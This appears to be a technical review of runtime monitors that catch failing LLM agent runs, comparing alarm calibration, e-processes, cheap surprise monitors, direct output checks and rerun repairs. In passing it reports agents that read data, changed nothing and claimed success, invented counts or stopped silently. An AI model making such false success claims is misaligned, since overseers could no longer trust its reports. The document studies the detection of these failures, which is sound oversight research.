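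Some alarms may respond to a task's difficulty rather than an error. Kumar and colleagues could predict failure with an AUROC of 0.69 from the gate's behaviour alone, before the executor had taken its first action. The live alarm does not use the gate's signals, but hard tasks may well also raise the token count and lengthen the reasoning during execution.

In other runs, the error is there from the start and never shows in the agent's behaviour. In one document-editing task, the planner made wrong assumptions about the required style, and the executor followed the plan smoothly and scored 0.29. The same executor scored 0.99 when the researchers supplied the right content. Its behaviour did not distinguish the two runs, so a lower threshold would not help, and a monitor would have to check the plan.

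### What acting on the alarms achieved

The researchers reran 70 of the 71 failed tasks with the alarm active at the 20% budget. When it went off, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, inspected the run and either wrote a short correction or forced a new plan, at most twice per task. The alarm went off in 38 of the 70 reruns, and the agent solved 23 of the tasks. With Claude Opus 5 as the planner from the start in every rerun, it also solved 23. The agent solved 17 of these tasks with both methods.

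The alarm may not have caused all 23 recoveries. An agent sometimes solves a task on a second attempt without help, and Kumar and colleagues consider 13 of the recoveries under each method consistent with this. They did not test interventions at random moments, which would have shown how much the timing of the alarm mattered.

At the same threshold, the monitor also raised false alarms on 46 of the 290 successful runs. When the researchers reran these tasks with the stronger model available, the agent failed 8 of them, although the stronger model never intervened in 2 of those 8. The net gain was therefore 15 tasks, from 290 to 305 of 361. Stopping every run at its alarm, at a false-alarm rate of 10%, would have cut output tokens by 28% but lowered the share of tasks solved from 80% to 72%.

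The limit on false alarms should therefore depend on what happens after an alarm. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates a break-even rate for robot monitors, the false-alarm rate above which acting on alarms does more harm than good. One monitor detected 88% of failures and had a break-even rate of 1.0%. Its threshold was set for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but the actual rate was 7.25%. If a computer-use agent had a similar break-even rate, certifying a limit that low would take more successful runs than Kumar and colleagues had.

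### Limits that hold at every step

Learn-then-Test limits false alarms over a whole run if future runs resemble the calibration runs, including in length. An e-process can give a limit that holds however long the run continues. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) describes an e-process as wealth in a betting game, like the one in Dubey and Huo's monitor. The wealth starts at $1 and does not grow on average if nothing is wrong.

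By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α on healthy behaviour is at most α. For a 5% limit, the threshold is $20. If the monitor stops betting when it reaches $20, its average final wealth on healthy runs is still at most $1. If more than 5% of healthy runs reached $20, they alone would push that average above $1.

This limit is valid at every step, so the operator can look at the wealth at any time and act on it. The price is a threshold that is higher than necessary for runs of limited length. de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, calculated the cost for a simple case, a coin that may land heads 60% of the time instead of 50%. The test can last up to 150 flips:

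| Threshold | False alarms (fair coin) | Recall (biased coin) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.95% | 0.64 |
| 13.15 | 4.99% | 0.71 |

With the threshold at 20, the test's false-alarm rate is little more than half of the 5% limit. Most of the gap comes from sequences that still had some wealth at flip 150 and could have reached $20 later. The rest arises because the wealth jumps past $20 instead of landing on it exactly. The lower threshold requires 0.42 nats less evidence, which shortens the delay by about 21 flips at 0.020 nats per flip. But with the lower threshold, the false-alarm rate can rise above 5% if the test continues beyond flip 150.

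If an agent is capped at 100 steps, its operator loses little by using an alarm threshold that is valid only up to the cap. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find one. The operator computes the e-process on healthy runs, records its highest value in each, and sets the threshold near the top of these values. The limit on false alarms then holds only if the horizon is fixed and the healthy runs resemble the new one.

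Kumar and colleagues also tried an e-process in place of their CUSUM. With false alarms limited to 10%, it raised alarms earlier but caught fewer failures. Its false-alarm rate was 9.7%, so unused room under the limit cannot explain why it caught fewer. Its bets seem to have separated failed runs from successful ones less well than the CUSUM did.

For a service that runs indefinitely, a false-alarm limit that holds however long the monitor runs can be worth its drawbacks. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared monitors for lasting changes in a language model that judges other systems' answers. The e-process, which has this kind of limit, raised false alarms in 3% of streams and had the shortest delay of the methods that stayed within their false-alarm limits. A common alternative, a test repeated on a rolling window, raised false alarms in 67% to 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

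### E-valuator

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, apply e-processes to single runs. Their method takes the scores that an existing verifier gives after each step. The verifier may be a language model that estimates the chance of success, or a process reward model, which rates each step of a solution. E-valuator then compares how likely the scores so far would be in a failed run and in a successful one:

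Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ),

where p₀ is the density for failed runs and p₁ the density for successful runs. If both densities are known exactly, Mₜ is an e-process, and no other e-process has a faster average growth of log-wealth on failed runs. Because p₀ covers whole failed runs, including those that go wrong late, a good start need not drive the ratio close to zero.

In practice, a classifier estimates the chance of success from the scores so far, and the method uses this estimate to calculate Mₜ, the ratio of the run's current odds of failure to the overall odds. If 60% of runs succeed overall and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance, the odds of failure have risen from 2/3 to 4, so Mₜ is 6.

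An estimated ratio is not an exact e-process, so Ville's threshold of 1/α loses its guarantee. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold from the highest value of Mₜ in each successful calibration run. With 100 such runs, a 10% limit on false alarms and 95% confidence, the threshold is the 96th value in ascending order. Four of these runs then raise false alarms, the same number allowed in the Learn-then-Test example. Unlike CURA, E-valuator also needs failed runs, because it must learn p₀.

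On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, they compared the methods at a budget of 40%:

| Method | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Calibrated threshold on single scores | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Ville's threshold, randomised at the last step | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Uncalibrated verifier | 0.84 | 0.60 |

E-valuator has the highest recall of the methods that stay within the false-alarm limit. But it raises more than twice as many false alarms as the calibrated threshold on single scores, so the table does not show how their recall would compare at the same false-alarm rate. A 40% limit would also be far too loose for most uses.

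On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, E-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average at a 30% budget, while the other methods took at least 6.8. Stopping runs early used 84% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. The step counts start at the beginning of the run rather than at the error, so they are not detection delays either. Many alarms came right after the first step, and some of these may reflect a hard problem rather than a mistake.

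### A single threshold against E-valuator

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (July 2026), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues tested whether this machinery is necessary. Their monitor raises an alarm as soon as one verifier score falls below a fixed threshold. They calibrated the threshold with two methods. The stricter method keeps the false-alarm rate within the budget with high probability, much like Learn-then-Test. The looser method keeps it within the budget only on average over possible calibration sets. With 100 successful runs and a 10% budget, the looser method allows nine alarms during calibration, while the exact test in CURA allows four.

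They compared both versions with two forms of E-valuator on MATH solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and by Mistral-7B, a much weaker model. The E-valuators caught more wrong solutions but raised their alarms later than the simple thresholds, which raised theirs about halfway through. E-valuator with Ville's threshold exceeded false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions, which can happen when the ratio is only an estimate. On two collections of harmful conversations and replies, the simple thresholds again raised alarms earlier, and each approach had the higher recall on one collection.

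Schirmer and colleagues define "detection delay" as the share of the run that passes before a correct alarm, regardless of when the error began. An alarm at step 5 of 10 scores 0.5 whether the error began at step 1 or step 5. Each monitor's average also covers only the failures it caught, so catching additional failures late can make it look slower. Suppose a simple threshold catches six of ten failures, all halfway through the run. If E-valuator catches the same six at the same time and two more 90% of the way through, its average is 0.6 instead of 0.5. Comparing the monitors only on failures that both caught would show whether E-valuator is really slower.

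The simple threshold can instead limit missed failures if the operator calibrates it on failed runs and accepts whatever false-alarm rate results. This suits tasks in which a missed error does far more harm than an interruption. Sadhuka and colleagues note that E-valuator could do the same by swapping the roles of successful and failed runs.

In one of these tests, the choice of signal mattered more than the choice of alarm rule. On Mistral's solutions, monitors that used a process reward model caught more than 90% of wrong answers at a budget of about 30%. The same monitors caught only about half when they used Mistral's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to collect.

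## A low-cost monitor tested across agent frameworks

Having a language model judge every step of a run can cost more than running the agent. In August 2026 Sunny Dubey published *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, which tests a much cheaper monitor on 2,823 runs. The agents were built with three frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools) and used either small open models or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The monitor takes about 200 microseconds per step, roughly a thousandth of the time a judge call takes. Dubey planted the failure in many runs, for example by corrupting a tool's results, so its onset is known.

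### How the monitor measures surprise

The monitor trains only on healthy runs. It uses several echo state networks, which are recurrent networks with fixed random internal connections. Training is fast because it adjusts only their output weights. The networks use the steps so far to predict measurements of the next step, such as its meaning, its length and whether a tool returns an error. The step's surprise is the gap between the predicted and actual measurements, compared with the usual gap on healthy runs. Each kind of measurement is a channel, and a separate CUSUM adds up the surprise in each channel.

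According to the paper's summary, the monitor catches 71% of failures with false alarms capped at 5%, and its AUROC is 0.872. Both results match those of a simulation in which a program generated the measurements without running a language model. Dubey calls that simulation "a cartoon of the mechanism" and bases no claims about deployment on it. The 71% is therefore a poor guide to how well the monitor would work on real agents.

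### Why accumulation needs several steps

Dubey compared the monitor with a method that has no memory and scores each step separately. The monitor's advantage depended on how many steps followed the onset:

| Steps after onset | Monitor's advantage in detection |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 0.09 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.14 |
| 9 or more | 0.40 |

A CUSUM such as CURA's subtracts an allowance from each score and adds the result to a running total. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the usual rule, which sets the allowance at half the shift that the user wants to detect quickly. For a shift of one standard deviation, the total then grows by half a standard deviation per step. A threshold of 4 gives false alarms in about 5% of healthy 20-step runs, and the total takes about eight steps to reach it after the shift.

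At the same false-alarm rate, a rule that looks at single steps needs a score of 2.8 standard deviations to raise an alarm. Each rule catches about 10% of such shifts within three steps of the onset. Within nine steps, the CUSUM catches about two-thirds and the single-step rule about 28%. The 0.09 advantage in short runs may come from the networks, which also retain information from earlier steps. Dubey's comparison does not separate the effect of the networks' memory from that of the CUSUM's.

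AUROC did not show the monitor's advantage. Averaged over eight sets of runs, it was 0.802 for the monitor and 0.807 for a simpler method based on how unusual each step is. But the monitor raised an alarm on 645 of 1,002 planted failures, and the simpler method on 429. A detector that combined the two relied almost entirely on the simpler method when few steps followed the onset of a failure, and mostly on the monitor when many did. The long runs in this test came from a simulator, so the effect may be smaller with real agents.

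Every monitor of this type missed slow changes of goal, even with more time. This is probably because the networks predict each step from the ones before it, so if an agent drifts slowly enough, each step is close to the prediction and little surprise accumulates. Dubey's monitors caught 66% to 86% of abrupt goal changes in four of five collections of real runs.

### Good ranking, almost no alarms

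Dubey also tried the monitor on AFTraj-2K, the collection in which most failed runs end within three steps of the onset. The monitor's AUROC was 0.745, but at a 5% false-alarm budget it caught only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as raising an alarm on a random 5% of runs would catch.

The two results are compatible because AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, while an alarm's performance depends on the few healthy runs with the highest scores. Suppose nine in ten healthy runs score below every failed run and one in ten scores above every failed run. The AUROC is 0.9, but a threshold that only 5% of healthy runs exceed catches no failures.

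Short runs explain part of the poor result. With AFTraj-2K's mix of run lengths, the advantages in the table would average about 0.13, compared with 0.40 for long runs. But some advantage should have remained, so the threshold or the signals must also have been a poor fit for these runs.

Even the AUROC may overstate the monitor's performance. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, built the collection to train their own auditor. They removed every successful run that contained an invalid tool call or a step that a language model flagged as off course. Real successful runs often contain such steps, so they would be harder to tell from failures. Run length alone can also separate successful runs from failed ones. On a set of customer-service runs, Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, reached an AUROC of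 0.716 just by counting steps.

### A new model needs a new baseline

A monitor calibrated on one model failed on another. Dubey calibrated it on healthy runs by Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to runs by Llama-3.1-8B on matched tasks. The AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After recalibration on Llama's own healthy runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885. Llama's failures were therefore detectable, but the baseline from Qwen's runs did not match Llama's normal behaviour.

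Adding up the scores makes such a mismatch worse. If the new model's healthy steps score slightly above the allowance, the total rises throughout the run, and long healthy runs end with higher totals than short failed ones.

Switching from Qwen2.5-7B to the smaller Qwen2.5-3B also lowered the AUROC to about chance, but recalibration raised it only to 0.556. The smaller model's failures may simply be hard to detect. Kumar and colleagues had a similar but milder problem when a new planner tripled CURA's false alarms.

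Naagarajan and Streif built a monitor that compares a model's internal activations with those from successful runs. When they made the agent's sampling more random, the old reference did only slightly worse than a new one, with an AUROC of 0.793 compared with 0.814. The old reference may still have worked because the model itself stayed the same.

Dubey's method requires at least 15 healthy runs to recalibrate the monitor. That may be enough to rank runs, but certifying a 5% limit by CURA's method takes at least 59. An operator who changes models often may therefore be able to rank runs long before the alarm is reliable.

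### Checking the work directly

Dubey also wrote checks that need no model of normal behaviour. One recomputes the total in the agent's answer from the tool results the agent received. Another confirms that the agent made every tool call the task required. Neither uses the correct answer, so both could run in deployment. Dubey compared them with the monitor on the same 120 runs:

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms on healthy runs |
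|---|---|---|
| Recomputed totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |

The checks caught more failures and raised fewer false alarms, so we can tell they did better without choosing a threshold. With only 63 healthy runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 4.6%. Dubey had written the checks after looking at these failures, so a fair test required new runs. On 120 new runs, the totals check caught 54% of failures and the two checks together caught 93%, with no false alarms on 64 healthy runs. Without any changes, the checks also caught all 110 failures on Llama-3.1-8B and raised no false alarms on the 10 healthy runs.

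The monitor's false alarms would matter even more if failures were rare. If one run in twenty failed, only about 14% of the monitor's alarms would be correct. Naagarajan and Streif calculated that 25% of their own detector's alarms would be correct at the same failure rate, and they recommend using the detector to decide which runs people review first.

A language model judge was no better than the monitor at finding failures. Dubey had planned to send it only suspicious steps and assumed it would detect 90% of failures. In Dubey's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 55%, with false alarms 5% of the time. It caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of cases with corrupted content.

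Advani found a similar weakness in personal-app tasks, where agents often read data, changed nothing and claimed success. Judges that saw the list of an agent's calls never exceeded an AUROC of 0.54, even when told that reading alone could not complete a task that required changes. A program can check directly whether the agent changed anything.

### When a check is hard to write

Dubey's tasks had totals to recompute and known lists of required calls. Many tasks have neither.

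A language model can try to write the check for each task. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write checks for 222 tasks, then tested the checks on hidden good and bad solutions. The best model in their common setup, GPT-6 Astra, wrote checks that rejected 94.6% of bad solutions but accepted only 67.4% of good ones. Rejecting the other good solutions would mean a false-alarm rate of about 33%, which is worse than that of Dubey's monitor.

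In one case, the agent was handling a credit-card request and the check allowed only a fixed list of tools. The list omitted a permitted read-only query, so the check rejected all nine correct solutions. Yin and colleagues analysed records from nine models and found that about 90% of false rejections came from checks that rejected every solution they were run on. Running a new check on one known good solution would expose most of these problems.

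Checks also depend on what the tools report. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) found that misleading wording in tool results led agents to make unsupported claims and led verifiers to accept them. When the same results were worded more clearly, the verifiers reversed their verdicts. Recomputing a total avoids wording problems, but if a tool returns only the first 50 of 80 invoices, the agent and the check will produce the same wrong total.

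When the check can read the real state, it can also correct the agent's final report. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), checking the result against the request reduced incorrect final claims and raised utility by an average of 0.28 on the study's scale across 144 matched pairs. The check made no difference for a GPT model that already reported its results cautiously.

### Repairing a failed run

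Dubey then returned 55 failed runs that the checks had flagged to a saved point and let the agent continue. Dubey ran each version of the repair three times. Simple resampling, which gives the agent another attempt without new information, shows how many recoveries are due to luck.

| What the agent received after the rollback | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Nothing new (simple resampling) | 16% |
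| An instruction to check its work again | 36% |
| The same, with the name of the failed check | 45% |
| The same, with the values the check found | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Only the 45% result remains statistically significant after correction for the number of versions tested. Giving the agent more information did not help further, although 26 of the 55 messages with values contained the correct total. Across all 120 runs, the best repair raised the share of correct results from 52% to 73%. It did not make any correct result wrong, because the checks had not flagged any correct runs.

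In a smaller test with planted failures, retries corrected four of five cases of goal drift but did not help when a tool was broken, because the tool returned the same bad result again.

An independent study, *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), supports the value of specific feedback, though with lower success rates. It tested repairs on 536 natural failures by three multi-agent systems, mostly on difficult web tasks. Up to three complete reruns fixed 6.9%. A single intervention at a suspicious step, with instructions based on the symptom, fixed 20.2%, compared with 3.7% for an intervention at a random step. The study did not separate the effect of choosing the right step from the effect of giving the right instructions.

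Some apparent repairs were lucky guesses. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. In a rerun, the agent gave the accepted answer, 30%, but reported that it had relied on general weather patterns because it lacked the records.

Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 original runs had at least one failed rerun. If every alarm triggers a rerun, false alarms can therefore turn successes into failures. At this failure rate, about 6 of the 11 good runs that the monitor flagged among Dubey's 120 would be lost. The monitor doesn't identify which check failed, so the 36% recovery rate for a general instruction is the fairer assumption. At that rate, reruns would recover about 11 of the 31 failures it caught, for a net gain of 5 correct runs, compared with 25 for the checks.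 The actual loss from false alarms would probably be smaller, because Luan and colleagues used harder tasks, on which success is more often due to luck.

### Planted failures and natural ones

Planting a failure gives researchers the exact onset they need to measure delay, but it can also leave traces that natural failures lack. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) altered the records of real coding runs to make a step appear to use an outdated version of a file. In the unaltered records, each step was linked to the latest event on its file. A simple rule that looked for broken links found every planted fault without analysing the task. The researchers made a second set without this trace, but they could not establish that it met their own evidence standards.

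In AFTraj-2K, Zhang and colleagues kept a planted error only if the run then failed. This leaves out errors that the agent recovered from, which are a common source of false alarms. For natural failures, several language models voted on when the failure began, so measured delays also depend on those models' judgement.

Dubey's monitors did badly on a small set of natural failures. Of 30 runs with more random sampling and no planted errors, 11 failed. The agent stopped silently in seven, invented a count in three and mixed in unsupported material in one. The monitors' AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.42, worse than chance. Even with a baseline from runs at the same sampling setting, they raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. A five-line check of whether the agent had completed the task caught all seven silent stops and raised no false alarms.

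A silent stop often has no clear onset. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 natural failures in customer service, looking for the action that put the goal out of reach, and found one in only 66. In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have completed the task, and the researchers by convention labelled the point where it gave up. This is usually the last step, so an alarm at the end of the run would have almost no measured delay. However, the share of failures with a verifiable decisive action varies widely, and reached 87% for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks.

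### Delay when a direct check is available

The totals check has to wait for the agent's answer. If an agent misreads a price at step 3 and gives its total at step 12, the check has a delay of nine steps. A monitor that raised an alarm at step 5 would have a delay of two. Both alarms come before anyone uses the answer, and the operator can roll back the run in either case. Waiting for the later alarm uses seven more steps of computation, which may be worthwhile for far fewer false alarms.

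If the agent sends an invoice at step 8, only the earlier alarm can prevent the mistake. But an operator could move the check to just before the invoice goes out, which would remove the monitor's timing advantage.

A check can also be fast and still miss most failures, so a short delay is only weak evidence that it would protect a user well. Another of Dubey's checks tests whether a tool's result has a form that the tool can produce. It raised 215 of its 218 alarms within one step of the start of the failure, and it raised none on 1,825 healthy runs. But it flagged only 46% of runs with corrupted content, 44% of those with loops and none with other planted failures.

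Behaviour is still worth monitoring when waiting for an answer wastes resources. In Dubey's tests, a rule that stops repeated actions ended looping runs at step 10 instead of step 30. Once an agent is looping, every further step is wasted, and it may never produce a final answer to check.

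## Predicting failure before a run ends

Dubey's monitor learns only from healthy runs. Two other systems from 2026, PrefixGuard and AgentForesight, also learn from failed ones. PrefixGuard estimates the risk that a run will end in failure, and it scores better the more of the run is left when it raises an alarm. AgentForesight has to recognise the step at which the run went wrong, and its developers measure timeliness from that step onward.

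### Training on final outcomes

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on runs labelled only with their final result. They used about 62,000 runs from four benchmarks: WebArena (tasks in a browser), τ²-Bench (customer service), SkillsBench (tasks from many fields) and TerminalBench (work on a command line). A small recurrent network reads a text record of each step and estimates the probability that the run will fail within the next H steps. Each value of H, the warning horizon, needs its own trained network.

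The training labels are based on the run's outcome. Step t of a run with T steps is a positive example if the run failed and T − t ≤ H, where H is the horizon. With a horizon of 3, a failed 20-step run gives positive examples at steps 17 to 20 and negative ones at steps 1 to 16. If the agent made its mistake at step 5, steps 5 to 16 are still labeled negative. With an unlimited horizon, every step of a failed run is positive, including the four before the mistake. These labels are easy to produce because nobody has to find the error, but they contain no information about when the error began.

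The labels also count every step of a successful run as healthy, even when the agent made errors along the way. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful retail runs against five store rules, such as not modifying an order whose status no longer allows it. They found violations in 21 runs, and in five of those the store's software had not blocked the action.

The researchers record the highest risk in each successful calibration run and set the alarm threshold near the top of these values. WebArena has 136 such runs, so a 10% false-alarm budget allows at most 12 of them to exceed the threshold. This method keeps false alarms within the budget only on average over possible calibration sets, as does the looser of the two methods that Schirmer and colleagues tried.

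### Catching failures just before the end

Lead here is the fraction of the run remaining at the first alarm, so an alarm at step 13 of a 20-step run has a lead of 0.35. The average lead covers all failed runs and counts each missed one as zero, unlike the median lead that Kumar and colleagues reported for CURA. An alarm at the last step counts as a miss.

PPM-LSTM, one of the older methods in the comparison, is a recurrent network whose only inputs are which tool the agent used and the status the tool returned. Another, PCA (principal component analysis), measures how poorly a run's mix of actions fits the patterns in successful runs. These two methods catch 81% to 100% of failed runs on every benchmark except WebArena, averaged over the horizons. But the average lead of all four older methods tested is only 0.03 to 0.12, compared with 0.15 to 0.39 for PrefixGuard.

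| Benchmark | Monitor | Recall | Lead | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | PCA | 41% | 0.03 | 11.1% |
| | PrefixGuard, horizon 3 | 51% | 0.04 | 7.4% |
| | PrefixGuard, unlimited | 66% | 0.40 | 9.1% |
| τ²-Bench | PCA | 100% | 0.08 | 8.7% |
| | PrefixGuard, horizon 3 | 99.7% | 0.17 | 12.3% |
| | PrefixGuard, unlimited | 88% | 0.55 | 10.8% |
| SkillsBench | PCA | 100% | 0.06 | 9.9% |
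| | PrefixGuard, horizon 3 | 74% | 0.06 | 9.0% |
| | PrefixGuard, unlimited | 70% | 0.56 | 10.1% |
| TerminalBench | PCA | 100% | 0.04 | 6.9% |
| | PrefixGuard, horizon 3 | 96% | 0.22 | 9.5% |
| | PrefixGuard, unlimited | 88% | 0.62 | 10.9% |

PCA has the highest recall on three benchmarks, but its alarms there come only one or two steps before the end of a run of average length. An operator could still hold back the final answer, but would save almost no computation. Catching every failed run is also suspiciously good for a method that only counts actions. The last few log entries of failed runs may contain some trace of the result, though Huang and colleagues did not test for this.

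PrefixGuard exceeded its 10% false-alarm budget on τ²-Bench at every horizon, with rates between 10.8% and 13.1%. Calibration and testing each used 718 successful runs, so chance differences between the two sets could explain most of the excess. They do not explain why PrefixGuard had a larger lead than PPM-LSTM. With an unlimited horizon, the two had similar false-alarm rates on this benchmark (10.8% and 10.3%), but PrefixGuard's lead was 0.55 and PPM-LSTM's was 0.16.

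PrefixGuard's large advantage over PCA on SkillsBench appears only at longer horizons. With a horizon of 3, it has the same lead time as PCA and catches fewer failures.

A language model used as a judge did much worse than PrefixGuard at predicting whether a run would fail within the next three steps. The measure was average precision, which is higher when a monitor ranks the positive steps above the others. On SkillsBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.08, about the same as random ranking, and PrefixGuard scored 0.59. But the task was unfavourable to the judge. Under the scoring rule, which was included in the judge's instructions, a failing run counts as negative if the failure is not imminent, so a judge that correctly reported a fatal mistake at step 5 of 20 would score lower for it. PrefixGuard could also learn from thousands of logs how runs on these benchmarks end.

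### Early alarms on sound runs

Lead rewards an alarm for coming early even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A monitor that ignores the agent and raises an alarm at the first step of a random 10% of runs stays within the false-alarm budget and has a lead of about 0.09. That is more than PCA achieves on any of the four benchmarks, and more than PrefixGuard achieves on WebArena or SkillsBench with a horizon of 3. LogBERT, one of the older methods, looks much like this random monitor on SkillsBench, where it catches 15% of failures with 10% false alarms and has a lead of 0.12.

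PrefixGuard's results with an unlimited horizon are far better than random, but something other than errors may trigger its alarms. Dividing lead by recall gives the average share of the run left at the alarm, among the failures it caught. On SkillsBench this is about 0.8, so the average alarm comes about a fifth of the way through the run. On TerminalBench it comes about 29% of the way through. In the failed terminal runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, the first visible sign of trouble typically came at about step 16 of 27. The comparison is rough because the agents differ, but many of PrefixGuard's alarms probably come before any visible sign of an error.

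One likely explanation is that the monitor recognises tasks that agents usually fail. Every task in the test data also occurs in the training data, and SkillsBench and TerminalBench each have only 89 tasks, with more than a hundred runs per task on average. The monitor may also recognise the style of a weak model. When Huang and colleagues replaced the recurrent network with one that averages the text of all the steps so far and ignores their order, the simpler network did about as well or better at long horizons. The order of events therefore seems to matter little for these forecasts. The researchers note that they have not measured performance on unseen tasks and agents.

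A forecast based on the task can still be useful, because an operator could give the task to a stronger model before spending anything on it. But a reviewer who responds to the alarm may find nothing to correct. In one 96-step run, apparently a failure, PrefixGuard raised an alarm at step 3 with a horizon of 32 steps. PrefixGuard's own training labels would count this alarm as wrong, because the run lasted another 93 steps. Yet the alarm's lead is 0.97, almost the highest possible.

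If we knew when the error began, we could use detection delay to identify alarms that came before it. When an alarm comes after the error begins, the delay and the lead in steps add up to the number of steps between the start of the error and the end of the run, so the lead can't exceed that number. For example, if a 20-step run ends three steps after the error begins, any alarm with a lead above 0.15 (three of the 20 steps) must have come before the error.

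### The decisive error

AgentForesight takes its definition of onset from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, the paper that introduced Who&When. A mistake is decisive if correcting it, with all earlier steps unchanged, would turn the failed run into a success. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, who built AgentForesight, write this roughly as

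k* = min { k : some correct replacement for step k allows a continuation that succeeds }.

Read literally, this definition often picks out the first step. Suppose an agent takes two harmless steps and then makes a choice that it gets wrong half the time. If we replace step 1 with another correct step and let the agent continue, it faces the same choice at step 3 and gets it right half the time. Step 1 therefore meets the definition, although nothing was wrong with it. The same is true of the first step of any task that the agent can sometimes solve. *HPFA* (2026), a method for finding errors in language models' reasoning, has the same problem because it also defines the root cause as the earliest step whose replacement can rescue the run.

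Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes this flaw and proposes choosing the latest step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. In the example, this rule correctly picks step 3. It also found the pivotal step in Shah's tests on small artificial models where that step was known. In longer runs, however, it could pick a step well after the mistake. If an agent copies a wrong figure at step 12 but might still notice it as late as step 30, the rule would pick step 30. An alarm at step 20 would then seem ten steps early, even though it came eight steps after the mistake.

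The annotators avoid the literal reading by considering only steps that contain a real mistake, but this makes the onset depend on their judgement of what counts as a mistake.

### Injected and natural failures

AFTraj-2K contains 1,158 successful and 1,114 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them using GPT-5.4-mini, on mathematics, programming and research tasks. About two-thirds of the failures, including all 247 in programming, are injected. The researchers replace a random step in a successful run with a faulty one, such as a calculation slip or an answer given too soon, so the onset is known exactly.

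Some injected errors are obvious. In one programming run, an agent had to write a function that checks for palindromes. At step 8, the testing tool reported that all tests had passed. The researchers rewrote step 9 so that the testing agent reported unresolved edge cases, and at step 10 it rejected the correct program. An auditor can catch this error by comparing steps 8 and 9.

To label natural failures, GPT-5.4 read the full run and the correct answer. Five calls each proposed up to three candidate steps. Three more calls checked whether each candidate existed, was a substantive error, caused the failure and was the earliest such error. The researchers kept a candidate if at least two of those three calls agreed that it met all four criteria. No person labelled these runs, and nobody reran the agents with the supposed mistake corrected.

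A typical natural error is less obvious. One task was to find the location of the hotel where Bill Cosby recorded his third album. At step 4, a search agent returned the hotel's name instead, and the manager submitted it as the answer.

### Training in two stages

The auditor is a 7-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After each step, it reads the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm and identifies the decisive step and the agent responsible.

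The first stage of training uses pairs of prompts that differ by a single step. One prompt ends just before the decisive error, so the right verdict is to continue, and the other includes the error, so the right verdict is to raise an alarm. Training makes the right verdict more likely than wrong verdicts that the untrained model produced.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model gets a reward of 1 for correctly letting a run continue and −1 for a false alarm or a missed error. The reward for a correct alarm increases as the reported step gets closer to the true one, and also depends on whether the model identified the right agent.

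The main score, Exact-F1, combines the share of failed runs in which the auditor reported exactly the decisive step with the share of its alarms that correctly identified that step. The untrained model scored 21.1 out of 100. Training with only the first stage raised this to 35.6, with only the second to 50.4, and with both to 66.4. The best general model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 46.6. Among the failures each auditor caught, the reported step was on average 0.59 steps from the labelled one for AgentForesight and 1.77 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

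AgentForesight's advantage is less certain on Who&When, which consists of failed runs from other systems. AgentForesight reported the right step 57.7% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 38.1% of the time. These percentages match 15 of 26 runs and 16 of 42 runs, which suggests that each covers only the runs in which that auditor raised an alarm. If so, GPT-4.1 found the right step in about as many runs as AgentForesight, and AgentForesight missed many more failures.

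### The reported step and the time of the alarm

Neither Exact-F1 nor the step distance measures detection delay. Both use the step that the auditor reports, regardless of when it raises the alarm. An auditor that waits until step 20 and then correctly reports step 6 gets full marks.

In a separate analysis, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared the time of the first alarm with the decisive step. Their percentages cover only caught failures, but their other figures allow us to calculate the numbers for all 163 failed test runs:

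| Auditor | Before the error | At the error | One step late | Later | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | 3 | 50 | 44 | 28 | 38 | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43 | 68 | 22 | 9 | 21 | 43.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73 | 56 | 12 | 3 | 19 | 85.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73 | 49 | 15 | 3 | 23 | 67.9% |

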